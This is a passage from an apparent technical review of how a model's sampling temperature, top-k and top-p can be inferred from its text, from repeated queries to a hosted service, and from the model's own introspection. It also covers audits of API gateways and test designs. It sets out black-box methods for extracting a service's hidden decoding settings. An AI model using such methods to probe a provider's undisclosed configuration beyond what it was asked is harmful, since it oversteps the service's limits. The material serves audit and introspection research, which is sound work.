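In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), GPT-4o's product ideas had an average similarity of 0.382 at T = 0, 0.374 at T = 0.5 and 0.321 at T = 1. These figures could be used to estimate the temperature of a new batch from the same model and prompt. If the batch had a similarity of 0.35, linear interpolation between the last two points would put its temperature at about 0.73. An error of 0.009 in the similarity, the margin the study gives for its T = 0 average, would move that estimate by less than 0.1. But the averages at T = 0 and T =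 0.5 differ by only 0.008, so a batch at 0.378 could have come from anywhere in that range.

The curve applies only to the model and prompt that produced it. In *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026), temperature affected the variety of word associations differently in different models. The prompt matters because one with a single obvious answer will make any temperature look low. *Analyzing the Instability of Large Language Models in Automated Bug Injection* (2025) found that code solutions were generally less alike at T = 1 than at T = 0, but stayed very similar for some problems.

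Variety does not always increase with temperature. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) studied conversations between models and found unexpectedly little difference in meaning between runs at T = 2 for some model families, possibly because incoherent conversations never develop distinct subjects. A tester should plot similarity against temperature over the whole range before relying on it, because a similarity that occurs at two temperatures is ambiguous.

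Comparing the wording as well as the meaning could help at low temperatures. The wording of the Llama 2 stories already differed from that of the most likely story at temperatures well below 1, and changed little more above 1. Similarity of meaning declined only slightly, and its values overlapped heavily across the temperature range.

### Human readers

No published study seems to have measured how accurately people can judge a text's temperature. Several studies have asked people to rate texts sampled at different temperatures, usually for quality or creativity. In *Turning Up the Heat* (2024), for example, participants scored creative writing generated at T = 1, 2 and 3 under two kinds of truncation.

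Parupudi and colleagues came closest to testing whether people can recognise temperature from text. Three co-authors ranked answers to 150 prompts by creativity, without knowing whether each answer was sampled at T = 0.3, 0.8 or 1.5. Their instructions put coherence first, and all three ranked the T = 1.5 answer last almost every time. Their average ranks for T = 0.3 and 0.8 were nearly equal.

Those rankings suggest that people would easily recognise untruncated text at T = 1.5, since it was largely gibberish. Someone who always identified it and guessed between the other two would label two-thirds of the answers correctly on average, against one-third by chance, even if they couldn't tell 0.3 from 0.8 at all. The raters might have distinguished those two better if the question had been about randomness rather than creativity, because two answers can be equally creative and still differ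 in how predictable their wording is.

A small study could test people directly by giving them the same pairs of texts that a model has judged, with the prompt, and asking which text came from the higher temperature. Most people would first need an explanation of temperature and a few labelled examples, and the model should get the same ones. With 200 independent judgements, a score near 50% would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, which is precise enough to show whether people come close to GPT-4's 83% on its own stories.

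## Recovering temperature, top-k and top-p by repeated queries

A single text gives only one draw from the distribution at each position, but sending a model the same prompt thousands of times and keeping only the first token of each answer gives thousands of draws from one distribution. The token frequencies approximate the output distribution at that position, and comparing them with the inner distribution, before the decoding settings are applied, reveals those settings. Naseh, Krishna and colleagues (2023) worked out the method in *Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models*, as did Ippolito, Carlini and colleagues (2023) in *Reverse-Engineering Decoding Strategies Given Blackbox Access to a Language Generation System*. The arithmetic still holds, but their accuracy figures are dated because they mostly used GPT-2, GPT-3 and open models of that period.

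### Temperature from the odds between two tokens

Let p_i and p_j be the inner probabilities of two tokens, and p'_i and p'_j the frequencies with which they appear. The logarithm of the inner odds is the difference between the two logits, and temperature divides that difference by T:

ln(p_i/p_j) = u_i − u_j

ln(p'_i/p'_j) = (u_i − u_j)/T

Dividing the first line by the second removes the logits:

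T = ln(p_i/p_j) / ln(p'_i/p'_j)

In the three-token example, A and B have inner probabilities of 0.67 and 0.24. Suppose A makes up 87% of the answers and B 12%. Before rounding, the log of the inner odds of A to B is 1 and the log of the observed odds is 2, so T is 0.5.

Truncation doesn't change this result. After removing tokens, the sampler multiplies the probability of every remaining token by the same number, which cancels when one probability is divided by another. With top-k = 2 in the example, C disappears and A and B rise to 88% and 12%, but their odds are still 7.4 to 1. Naseh and colleagues prove this for top-k, top-p and the two together, with temperature applied first. It also holds if truncation comes first, because rescaling doesn't change the odds then either. The reader can therefore find the temperature without knowing the truncation rule or the order of operations.

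Two tokens are enough in principle to estimate the temperature, but the estimate is poor if their probabilities are nearly equal. In the diagram that introduces Naseh and colleagues' attack, the prompt is "Students opened their", and the inner probabilities are 0.064 for "eyes" and 0.059 for "doors". At the diagram's implied temperature of about 0.7, an estimate from these two words alone would have a standard error of about 0.24, even after 10,000 queries.

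As with the likelihood estimate, the ideal split between two tokens is about 92% to 8%, which gives a standard error of about 1.5T/√N, where N is the number of answers that contain either token. At T = 0.8, the standard error is 0.04 for 1,000 answers and 0.012 for 10,000. Low temperatures require a pair whose inner probabilities are closer together. At T = 0.1, B would appear only about once in 22,000 queries, while a pair with inner probabilities of 0.56 and 0.44 would give the ideal split.

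Estimating the temperature requires counting tokens exactly as the model produces them. Suppose the model's probabilities at T = 1 are 0.3 for "red", 0.3 for "Red" and 0.4 for "blue". At T = 0.5 they become about 0.26, 0.26 and 0.47. Someone who merges the two spellings would compare odds of 0.6 to 0.4 at T = 1 with observed odds of 0.53 to 0.47, and wrongly conclude that T is about 3.4.

Extra tokens provide a check on the inner probabilities. If these are right, every pair of tokens should give the same temperature, apart from sampling error. If A and B give 0.5 but B and C give 0.9, the inner probabilities are probably wrong.

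### Why counting to k takes so many queries

Under top-k truncation, exactly k different tokens can appear at any position, so the reader can find k by counting the different first tokens in repeated answers to the same prompt, without seeing the model's internal probabilities. The count is only a lower bound until every permitted token has appeared. A token with probability q is missing from all N answers with probability (1 − q)^N. If q is 0.0001, the chance of missing it after 50,000 queries is still 0.7%.

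The ideal prompt would make all the permitted tokens equally likely. Ippolito and colleagues point out that working out how many queries will reveal them all is then the coupon collector's problem, which is to find how many random coupons someone must draw to complete a set. With 2k ln k queries, the chance of missing any token is at most 1/k. The table compares 2k ln k with the number of queries Naseh and colleagues used to find k for GPT-2, which may be somewhat more than the minimum.

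| k | Equally likely tokens | GPT-2, T = 1 | GPT-2, T = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 204 | 700 | 1,500 |
| 40 | 295 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 60 | 491 | 1,500 | 5,000 |
| 80 | 701 | 4,000 | 15,000 |
| 100 | 921 | 8,000 | 20,000 |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.8 at least doubles the number of queries needed, because it makes the rare tokens rarer. A tester who can set the temperature and wants to discover a hidden top-k should therefore raise the temperature. Top-k keeps the same tokens at any temperature, and the rare ones appear sooner when the temperature is higher.

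Ippolito and colleagues looked for prompts that spread the probability over many tokens. Such prompts were hard to find. When a list of random digits happened to end in 2, 4 and 6, the model strongly favoured 8. One prompt they used asked for a list of nouns "chosen completely randomly" and gave 16 random examples, and another did the same for adverbs. Their program sent both prompts in batches of 100 and stopped when the counts from the two prompts matched and every token had appeared at least twice, or after 3,200 answers to each prompt.

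They tested it on 100 simulated services for each of four models, with k drawn at random from 1 to 500, and report average errors of 0.9 to 2.3. These can't be averages of the absolute error. The average for GPT-2 XL was 0.9, but a fifth of its estimates missed by more than 5, which alone would bring the average absolute error to at least 1.2. Overestimates and underestimates may have cancelled out. Between 71% and 81% of the estimates were within 5 of the true k, and for GPT-2 XL accuracy fell when k was above about 300.

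### Top-p from the tokens that appear

Under top-p truncation, the sum of the inner probabilities of all the tokens that appear is an upper bound on p. The same sum without the least likely of those tokens is a lower bound.

At T = 1 with top-p = 0.9, only A and B appear in the three-token example. A has a probability of 0.67, and A and B together have 0.91, so p lies between those two values. If a second prompt has four possible tokens with probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.12 and 0.08 before truncation, and only the first three appear, then p is between 0.80 and 0.92. Together, the two prompts narrow p to between 0.80 and 0.91.

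The same upper limit can be computed from a single token. The sampler divides each remaining probability by the sum of those it kept, so p_i/p'_i equals that sum. In the example, 0.67/0.73 is again about 0.91. With this ratio, the reader doesn't have to wait for every rare token to appear, but the result depends heavily on the exact inner probability of the token used. Naseh and colleagues prefer the ratio, and suggest adding up the kept probabilities instead when the inner probabilities are only approximate.

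If the temperature isn't 1, the reader first estimates it and applies it to the inner probabilities. This assumes the service applies temperature before top-p. If it doesn't, the estimate of p would be wrong.

The reader can tell which kind of truncation a service uses by comparing how many distinct tokens appear after different prompts. Under top-k = 2, two tokens appear after any prompt. Under top-p = 0.9, two appear in the three-token example, but nine would appear after a prompt with ten equally likely tokens. Ippolito and colleagues compared their adverb prompt with "She came to visit in the month of", which has about a dozen plausible continuations, and found that the counts differed clearly except when p was close to 0 or 1. There, both rules become either greedy decoding or unrestricted sampling.

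However, the month prompt would be a poor way to measure a top-k of 40. Besides the months, the permitted tokens would all be implausible words that might not appear even in thousands of answers, so the count could stop at 12 or 13 and be mistaken for the effect of top-p.

### Six stages, from greedy decoding to combined settings

Naseh and colleagues combine these calculations into a sequence that also identifies decoding methods without random sampling:

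1. Send the same prompt repeatedly. If the answers vary, the service samples.
2. If they don't vary, ask for one token, then two, then three, and so on. Greedy decoding only ever extends its earlier answer, while beam search may revise it, for example from "doors to the public" to "doors for the first time".
3. If the service samples, estimate the temperature from the odds.
4. Count the different tokens after several prompts. Equal counts indicate top-k.
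5. If the counts differ, calculate p_i/p'_i. A value below 1 indicates top-p.
6. Repeat this for other prompts. If the value varies widely, the service probably applies top-k before top-p.

The method needs to find the temperature early because the fifth stage uses it to calculate p. The sixth stage is less accurate because, to separate k from p, it assumes that top-p keeps the same share of the probability after both prompts, which is only approximately true. When the true settings were k = 40 and p = 0.8, it estimated k = 35 and p = 0.83.

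For nine combinations of temperature and truncation on GPT-2, the estimated temperature was 0.002 to 0.010 too high. The error was at most 0.005 on GPT-3 and reached 0.02 on GPT-Neo, an open model. About 10,000 queries gave a good temperature estimate, but 1,000 did not, which is consistent with the standard error of 0.04. 5,000 queries were enough to estimate p, and the estimates on GPT-2 were within about 0.004 of the true value. In a final test on 100 simulated services with random settings, the six stages identified the right combination of methods every time.

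The researchers ran all these services themselves, chose the decoding rules and knew which model was running, so the results show that the arithmetic works when the model's probabilities are correct. A provider could also easily distort the estimates. When the service replaced a tenth of its tokens at random with other likely ones, the method estimated true temperatures of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 as 0.79, 0.92 and 1.07.

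The queries cost little even then, and they still do. Naseh and colleagues put the worst case at 400,000 queries, which would have cost between $0.80 and $40 depending on the version of GPT-3. In July 2026, Bruckner collected about 326,000 one-word answers from 165 chat models for $34.44, or roughly a dollar per 10,000 (*One Token Is Enough*, 2026).

### Where the inner probabilities come from

The temperature calculation needs the inner probabilities of at least two tokens. OpenAI's GPT-3 API returned these when Naseh and colleagues wrote their paper. If a provider returns only text, the reader needs a reference model to estimate them, and the choice of model matters a great deal.

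Ippolito and colleagues estimated p for services built on five models, using first GPT-2 Base and then GPT-3 Davinci as the reference. The table gives the share of estimates within 0.05 of the true p.

| Model behind the service | GPT-2 Base as reference | GPT-3 Davinci as reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Base | 93% | 8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 82% | 7% |
| Pythia 2.7B | 88% | 7% |
| BLOOM 3B | 77% | 7% |
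| GPT-3 Davinci | 23% | 51% |

They drew p at random between 0 and 1, so someone who answered 0.5 every time would have been within 0.05 of the true value in about 10% of cases. With Davinci as the reference, the estimates for the other four models were no better than that. With GPT-2 Base as the reference, the estimates were good for Pythia and BLOOM, which came from different developers, so a shared developer isn't essential. The method requires the reference model and the model being tested to have similar probabilities for the particular prompt.

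A hidden instruction added by the service changes the inner probabilities too. Naseh and colleagues reduced this effect for story-writing services by sending a very long story to continue, so that a short hidden instruction made little difference to the next token. They used the base model without the instruction as their reference, and estimated GPT-2 temperatures of 0.65, 0.8 and 0.9 as 0.64, 0.79 and 0.89. This may not work on a current assistant with a long system prompt, because chat models are trained to give such instructions special weight.

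If another service offers the same model with an adjustable temperature, the reader can set it to 1, turn truncation off, and use the measured frequencies to estimate the model's probabilities before temperature and truncation are applied. But two services may run the same model differently, and those differences would distort the estimated settings. Bruckner compared 34 pairs of providers that supposedly offered the same model and found that 10 differed by more than would be expected even between different models. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* reports significant differences in 14 of 15 such pairs, which it attributes to compressed weights and differences in low-level software.

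### ChatGPT's top-p, and why chat models are harder

Ippolito and colleagues also tried to estimate p for ChatGPT in December 2022 and January 2023. They asked it to complete sentences with a month or a date and to report rolls of a 20-sided and a 100-sided die. Their reference was whichever of five GPT-3 versions gave the most similar answers. The four prompts gave estimates of 0.84, 0.74, 0.79 and 0.86 for p, an average of 0.81.

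Nobody outside OpenAI could check that figure, and there are good reasons to doubt it. The four estimates differ by up to 0.12, although the method aims to come within 0.05 of the true value. The estimate for the 20-sided die uses only 115 answers. ChatGPT reported only 14 of the 20 numbers, but even without truncation, a number with a probability of 0.5% would be missing from 115 answers 56% of the time. The calculation also used an assumed temperature of 1.

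The six numbers may be missing more because of the model than because of the sampler. Alignment tuning concentrates a model's probabilities on a few answers, so a prompt that seems likely to give even frequencies often doesn't. Bruckner's survey included requests for random numbers, letters, colours and coin flips, in four languages and at temperature 1. The most common answer typically made up 71% of responses. The typical entropy was 1 bit, the same as for a fair coin, while an even choice among 100 numbers would have 6.6 bits.

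Changing the decoding settings doesn't fix this. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) found that when models had to draw numbers from a bell curve, their samples failed a statistical test at every temperature up to 10. *The Randomness Floor* (2026) also reports that models' probabilities stay concentrated even when the prompt contains as little context as possible.

This hurts the counting methods most, since they depend on seeing rare answers. Temperature is easier to recover, because two answers with frequencies of 71% and 20% make a usable pair. But the reader needs the chat model's own probabilities before temperature is applied. If tuning had doubled every logit, a reader who used the base model as the reference would get half the true temperature. Every pair of tokens would give the same wrong figure, so the consistency check would not reveal the mistake.

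The odds formula doesn't apply to reasoning models, because they generate hidden text before the first visible token. This text differs from one query to the next, so the token's measured frequency is an average over many distributions. Bruckner excluded models whose reasoning couldn't be turned off, and also some leading chat services that used 40 to 60 tokens for each one-word answer without showing any reasoning.

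### Caching and routing

The method assumes that every query produces a fresh draw from the same model. A service that returns stored answers to repeated prompts will appear to use greedy decoding, and so will one that reuses its random seed. Ippolito and colleagues raise both possibilities. Starting each prompt with a different short number can avoid the problem. The inner probabilities then vary slightly between queries, but a reader with the model's weights can calculate them for each prompt and combine all the answers in one likelihood estimate.

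Routing can make greedy decoding look like top-k sampling. If a service divides queries at random among three models that all use greedy decoding and give different answers, three tokens will appear, as they would under top-k = 3. Changing the prompt doesn't by itself expose this error, but comparing the number of distinct tokens across prompts might, because the three models would sometimes agree and produce only one or two.

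*Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) lists switching models and modifying the user's input among the things a gateway may do without the user's knowledge. *API-TAIL* shows how switching models affects a temperature estimate. At a requested temperature of 0.5, its fitted value averaged 0.498 when the intended model answered every request and 0.567 when another model answered 10% of them. The intended model assigned low probabilities to the other model's tokens, which a reader could easily mistake for the effect of a higher temperature.

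These newer audits are the closest successors to the 2023 methods, but most are designed to identify the model and treat its settings as nuisance parameters. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* explicitly excludes temperature from its targets, because a provider that charges by the token gains nothing by changing it. Nobody seems to have published a full recovery of temperature, k and p from a commercial service since the attempt on ChatGPT.

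### The randomness left at temperature zero

A newer use of repeated queries is to measure how random a service's output is when the requested temperature is 0. A server processes many users' requests together, and the size of this batch can affect rounding enough to reverse the ranking of two almost equally likely tokens. The rest of the answer may then differ.

Messina and Scotta (2026), in *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models*, express this leftover variation as a temperature. A service's "background temperature" is the temperature at which an otherwise perfectly repeatable system would vary as much as the service does at a nominal temperature of zero, averaged over the conditions in which the service runs. This variation complicates the first of the six stages above, because a service that uses greedy decoding may give varying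 answers and so appear to sample.

To estimate it, Messina and Scotta sent each of 200 questions to OpenAI's gpt-4.1-nano 100 times at temperature 0, with answers limited to 32 tokens. For each question, they recorded the share of answers that matched the most common one. They then ran a small open model, SmolLM3-3B, on the same questions at a range of temperatures, 32 times each, and found that its shares were most similar at temperature 0.05. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the reference, the best match was 0.10, so they averaged the two. They tested three other models in the same way on 30 of the questions.

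| Model | SmolLM3 as reference | Llama 3.2 as reference | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-nano | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.075 |
| gemini-2.0-flash | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.065 |
| grok-3-mini | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.015 |
| claude-sonnet-4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zero for claude-sonnet-4 means that for each of the 30 questions, all 100 answers were identical. Rounding differences would have more chances to appear in longer answers.

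A temperature of 0.075 is very low. If one token is twice as likely as another at temperature 1, the second would appear in about one in 10,000 draws at 0.075. If the second is only 10% less likely, it would appear in about 20% of draws, so nearly all the variation occurs when the top tokens are almost equally likely. Rounding errors also matter only in those cases, so the comparison is reasonable, but they may not produce the same frequencies as a true temperature would.

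These estimates are rough. The choice of reference changes the estimate for gpt-4.1-nano by a factor of two. The estimates may also be too high, because the hosted model had 100 runs per question and the reference had only 32, which gave the hosted model more chances to vary. If a question gets a different answer 1% of the time, at least one such answer will appear in 63% of sets of 100 runs but only 27% of sets of 32. Using 32 runs for both would remove this bias.

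The estimate also means little if the service silently ignored the request for a temperature of zero. This happened with OpenAI reasoning models on OpenRouter in *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which gave models an economics exam. *API-TAIL* compared answers to 20 prompts at T = 0 and T = 1 and found that 6 of 36 services ignored the temperature.

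## What a model could know about its settings that an outside reader could not

In ordinary use, a model can't estimate its own temperature better than an outside reader who has the same weights (the numbers set during training) and the same tokens. The network computes numbers called activations as it processes and generates text, but these contain no information about the temperature beyond what is in the tokens. The model could still estimate it better than readers who lack its weights or can't see part of its context, as is the case for most readers of a hosted model's text.

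### Why the author has no extra evidence

The argument has five steps:

1. The weights and the tokens so far determine the activations. This includes the ones that the network stores for each token, called keys and values, to avoid recomputing them.
2. The sampler applies the temperature after the network has finished, and adds only the chosen token to the text.
3. The temperature therefore affects later activations only by affecting which tokens the sampler picks. For a given series of tokens, the activations are the same at every temperature.
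4. The best judgement that anyone can make is therefore the one that makes full use of the tokens. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each temperature given the tokens, called the posterior, is proportional to P(T) × Π p_T(token | earlier tokens). P(T) is how likely that temperature was before anyone read the text, and the product is the likelihood calculated from the logits.
5. An outside reader with the weights and the tokens can calculate the same posterior.

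*Sequential KV Cache Compression via Probabilistic Language Tries* (Magarshak, 2026) proves the first step for the stored keys and values and concludes that they hold no information beyond the tokens. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on six open models with 135 million to 4 billion parameters. Each model generated 30 tokens by greedy decoding, once with the stored keys and values and once recomputing everything, and the tokens were identical every time.

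Suppose a judge sees one token from the three-token vocabulary, in which A, B and C have logits 2, 1 and 0, and has to decide whether it was sampled at T = 0.5 or T = 2. Both temperatures are equally likely beforehand.

| Token | Probability at T = 0.5 | Probability at T = 2 | Best answer | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.5 | 63% |
| B | 0.12 | 0.31 | 2 | 72% |
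| C | 0.02 | 0.19 | 2 | 92% |

A judge who always gives the best answer is right 68% of the time overall. The model that produced the token can't do better, because after a B its activations are the same whichever temperature the sampler used. A longer text raises the limit equally for the judge and the model. The same reasoning covers top-k, top-p and the order in which the sampler applies them.

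*In-Context Neurofeedback* says that a model has strict privileged access to a fact if it can reliably recover the fact from its internal states but readers of its input and output can't. The definition gives the sampling process as an example of such a state. But the tokens are the only record an ordinary sampler leaves in the network, so temperature cannot meet the definition.

### What the argument assumes

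The first step assumes that the same tokens always produce exactly the same activations, which is only approximately true. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (2026) reports that, in 16-bit arithmetic, running a model with stored keys and values gives systematically different results from running it without them, because the two methods add numbers in a different order. The activations therefore depend slightly on how the model was run.

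Those traces could reveal the temperature only if the temperature changed how the program ran. This might happen with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. The temperature affects how many drafted tokens the large model accepts, and so where the next check begins. No one seems to have looked for such a trace, and it is hard to see how a model would have learned to read it.

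The argument also assumes nobody has altered the activations. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), researchers added the internal pattern for a concept to the middle layers of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model while it processed the first turn of a conversation. They then removed the pattern and asked about it in a second turn. The model could detect the change, even though the words of the first turn were fixed in advance and only the stored keys and values carried any trace of it. An ordinary sampler does not alter the stored keys and values in this way.

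Both readers must also have the same tokens, not just the same text. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) explains that the word "cat" with the space before it can be a single token or several shorter ones. A tokenizer, the program that converts text into tokens, always splits the same text in the same way, but a sampler can produce an unusual split. If unusual splits are more common at high temperatures, the original tokens contain evidence about the temperature that the text does not. A model that judges its text in the same response still has those tokens. If a second request sends the text back as characters, the tokenizer splits it the usual way, and the model loses that evidence too.

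### When part of the context is hidden

A reasoning model may generate far more text than it shows. Suppose it produces 1,800 tokens of hidden reasoning and a 200-token answer, all at T = 1. If the tokens are as informative as those in the three-token example, a likelihood estimate of the temperature has a standard error of about 0.11 from the answer alone and about 0.03 from all 2,000 tokens. The model could estimate its temperature much more precisely than its users could. The provider, which can see the reasoning, could estimate it equally well. If the service deletes the reasoning before the user asks about the temperature, the model loses this advantage.

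A hidden system prompt can help the model in the same way. If the prompt calls for whimsical prose, the model can allow for that when estimating its temperature, but an outsider who doesn't know about the instruction will overestimate the temperature.

Sometimes the context states the temperature, for example in a developer's note or the log of an earlier request, and the model can simply repeat it. A tester can check how much a model relies on such statements by inserting a false one, such as "temperature: 0.2" before a text sampled at 1.2. If the model repeats the false value, its correct answers with true notes are not evidence that it can infer the temperature from text.

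A model may also have learned a default setting during training. If a hosted model's temperature is fixed at 1, the answer "1" is always right, but anyone who reads the provider's documentation can give it. This knowledge belongs in P(T), the probability of each temperature before reading the text. It doesn't help if the tester chooses the temperature at random and tells every judge the possible values.

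### When the outsider lacks the weights

A model computes its own logits whenever it reads text it wrote, while an outside reader without the weights has to guess which words the model would normally have chosen. This advantage may be small if the reader has a similar model, since some models in *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models* estimated the temperature of a closely related model's text about as well as that of their own.

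The closest positive evidence comes from Binder and colleagues, who found that fine-tuned models predicted their own behaviour better than other models trained on that behaviour did. This doesn't conflict with the limit on temperature judgements, because the other models did not have the first model's weights. Anyone with those weights could have run the model and observed its behaviour directly.

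Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) note in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a model could achieve this result by simulating its own computation, as Binder and colleagues acknowledge. The same skill could help a model infer its temperature. If it could work out what it would most likely have written, it could check how often the text departs from that.

Later studies disagree about how widely the advantage applies. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), models learned to describe aspects of a target model's internal processing, such as the effect of changing its activations. The target described itself more accurately than other models did, even when those models were more capable. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no such advantage when Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each learned to predict how changes to a prompt would affect its own answers and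 the other's. Each model, when trained on the other's data, predicted these effects as well as the other did. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the overall evidence for privileged access as mixed.

Song and colleagues found that models judged their own temperature no better than other models did. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites this result as a sign that apparent introspection may be general reasoning about language models. The other models did not have the weights of the model that wrote the text, so that model could have done better. If they had had its weights and calculated the posterior, it could not have beaten them, and the tie would have been no evidence.

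### Models that set their own temperature

Some systems choose the temperature from the context instead of using one fixed value. *Read the Room Before Your Model Generates* (2026) traces this work back to at least 2020. In the more recent systems, the network's own activations control the sampler, which seems to give the model the knowledge of its settings that ordinary models lack.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The End of Manual Decoding*, attached two small networks to existing language models. At each token, one network takes the model's final activations and outputs a temperature. The other takes the same activations and that temperature and outputs a top-p value. Training the networks took 400 steps and left the original models unchanged.

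The model sometimes raised both settings when asked for more varied answers and lowered them when asked for more certain ones, and further training made this reliable. On 100 questions, the average temperature was 0.72 without a request, 0.61 with a request for low diversity and 0.82 with one for high diversity. The low-diversity request lowered the temperature on 99% of the questions. But a request for no randomness at all lowered it only modestly.

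That last result suggests a good test of self-knowledge, which Wang and colleagues did not run. After asking for no randomness, a tester could ask the model what its average temperature had been. An answer near zero would be wrong, and would suggest that the model was repeating the request. An answer close to the values from the head would be more impressive. But an outside reader with the weights, including those of the heads, could calculate those values exactly, because the tokens determine the hidden state, which determines the temperature.

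*Look Inward to Explore Outward* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the temperature is partly random. The head reads the hidden state and produces three numbers. The first sets the probability of changing the temperature at the current token. If a change occurs, the system draws a new value between 0.6 and 1.5 from a distribution whose shape is set by the other two numbers. Otherwise, the temperature stays the same.

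Zhou and colleagues trained the head by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers to maths problems. They alternated between updating the language model with the recorded temperatures held fixed and updating the head with the recorded tokens held fixed. Average accuracy on six maths benchmarks was 30.5% for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 40.9% for a 4-billion-parameter one. The best alternative, which lowered the temperature on a preset schedule, scored 29.4% and 39.7%.

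The trained head chose higher temperatures for harder problems and at words such as "assume" and "consider", and lower ones during calculations. The hidden state therefore contains information about which temperature would be useful next, but it doesn't record the temperature used, because in this design the drawn value goes to the sampler and not back into the language model. The model's activations reveal how likely each temperature was, but an outsider with all the weights can work that out too, and neither the model nor the outsider has access to the drawn value. A designer could give the model an advantage by feeding each drawn temperature back into the network.

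Parhar (2025), in *Getting an LLM to Set Its Own Temperature*, took a simpler approach that does put the setting where the model can read it. Parhar's program lets Qwen2.5-7B request a new temperature by calling a tool, a function outside the model. The model might use a low temperature to solve a sum and then request a higher one to write an abstract poem about the answer. The request stays in the context, where both the model and a user who can see the tool calls can read it later. If the tool failed to apply the change, both would read the wrong value.

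### Better information or lower cost

A model with no better information than an outside reader might still infer its settings with less computation. Song and colleagues allow for this by counting a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than any process an outsider could use with equal or less computation.

Suppose a model with 70 billion parameters has just written a 200-token story and still has its activations in memory. Asking about the temperature and getting a reply takes another 30 tokens. An outside reader who calculates the likelihood has to process the 200 tokens of the story. The cost of processing a token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so, ignoring the original prompt, the relative costs are:

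| Judge | Tokens processed | Parameters | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author, with activations in memory | 30 | 70 billion | 10.5 |
| Copy of the author, starting from the text | 200 | 70 billion | 70 |
| Small model from the same family | 200 | 1 billion | 1 |

The copy uses almost seven times as much compute as the author, but only because the author has already processed the story. If the operator gave the copy the stored activations, most of the difference would disappear. The small model uses less compute than either. The author therefore has a compute advantage only if no small related model or simple word-counting classifier can assess the text equally well. A tester who claims such an advantage needs to include these models and classifiers in the comparison.

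### How close models come to the limit

No one seems to have calculated the best possible score on the texts from any self-estimate test, so the gap between models' scores and that limit is unknown. It is probably large, because GPT-4's guesses at the temperatures of its own stories tracked the true values much less closely than a likelihood estimate should.

The network's structure may be part of the reason. To estimate the temperature well, a model has to compare the tokens in the text with its own predictions. Qasim and colleagues describe how each layer computes a token's keys and values from the activations entering that layer. The network finishes predicting the next token only at the end of the last layer, so later tokens can't attend to that final prediction. They can attend to an almost finished prediction, but only in the last few layers, which leaves little room for comparing it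 with the token that the sampler picked.

A model with tools could avoid this problem. Comșa and Shanahan suggest that models could investigate their own states by running short programs. A model with access to its log-probabilities could run the likelihood calculation and report the result. It would then reach the limit by the same method as an outside reader.

No published study appears to have trained models to report their temperature or looked for it in their activations, either. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) cites a 2026 paper on whether models recognise added noise and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. However, both disturb the activations directly, whereas temperature does not.

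A researcher could look for temperature in the activations by training a probe, a simple classifier that takes the activations as input. A successful probe would show only that the network had computed something related to temperature from the tokens, not that it had received the temperature itself. If the probe succeeded where the model's own answers failed, the activations would contain evidence that the model didn't use when asked.

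Singh and colleagues re-examined a task in which models learned from examples to predict labels derived from their own activations. A classifier given only the input tokens' initial representations, before any layer had processed them, did at least as well as the models. Their experiments suggest that, as a control, a temperature probe should have to outperform a classifier trained on those initial representations. If it doesn't, the probe may be detecting only which words appear in the text.

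### Designing a fair comparison

A fair test needs text from a model whose weights are public, so that the tester can calculate the best possible score. It also helps to have two models of similar ability each write texts and judge both sets. A model that is simply the better judge will score higher on both sets, whereas an advantage in judging one's own text will make each model do relatively better on the set it wrote.

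The tester chooses two temperatures, such as 0.7 and 1.2, and generates one text at each from the same prompt. Truncation and reasoning should be off while the models write. Each judge then sees the prompt and both texts, learns which two temperatures produced them, and says which text came from the higher one. The conditions should be the same for every judge:

- The author and the outsiders should get the same question, in the same words, in a new conversation.
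- Every judge should answer at the same temperature, and should see each pair in both orders.
- If the models share a tokenizer, the tester should supply the original tokens. Otherwise, every judge should get plain text.

In a separate run, researchers could tell the model that wrote the texts either that they are its own or that another model wrote them, to see whether the label alone changes its answers.

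To find the best possible score, the tester uses the author's logits to calculate each text's log-probability L(T) at both temperatures. Text 1 is more likely to be the high-temperature one if L₁(1.2) − L₁(0.7) is greater than L₂(1.2) − L₂(0.7). For example, if text 1 has values of −212 at 1.2 and −218 at 0.7, and text 2 has −205 and −203, the differences are 6 and −2, so the odds that text 1 came from the higher temperature are e⁸ to 1, or about 3,000 to 1. This calculation should use the original tokens, even if the judges see plain text, to give a true upper limit.

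A short pilot can show how long the texts should be. If the calculation gets nearly every pair right, every judge may be able to do well by ordinary reading, and if it gets only 55% right, no judge can do well. A length at which it scores about 90% leaves room for the judges' scores to differ.

The tester should include both an outsider closely related to the author and an unrelated one, because an outsider whose probabilities closely match the author's can do well without any access to the author. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) controls for the similarity between two models' predictions for this reason. The tester can also run the likelihood calculation with each outsider's logits to see how much that outsider could have inferred.

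| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Each author beats the outsiders but not the likelihood calculation | The author uses its own probabilities, which outsiders can only approximate |
| All judges tie, well below the calculation | The text contains evidence that none of them uses |
| All judges tie, close to the calculation | Any good reader can find the evidence |
| An author clearly beats the calculation | The author had extra information, or the calculation used the wrong tokens, logits or settings |

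Researchers could repeat the test after fine-tuning each model, in one version on its own labelled texts and in another on the same amount of labelled text from the other model. This would show whether an advantage appears only after training, as Binder and colleagues' work might suggest.

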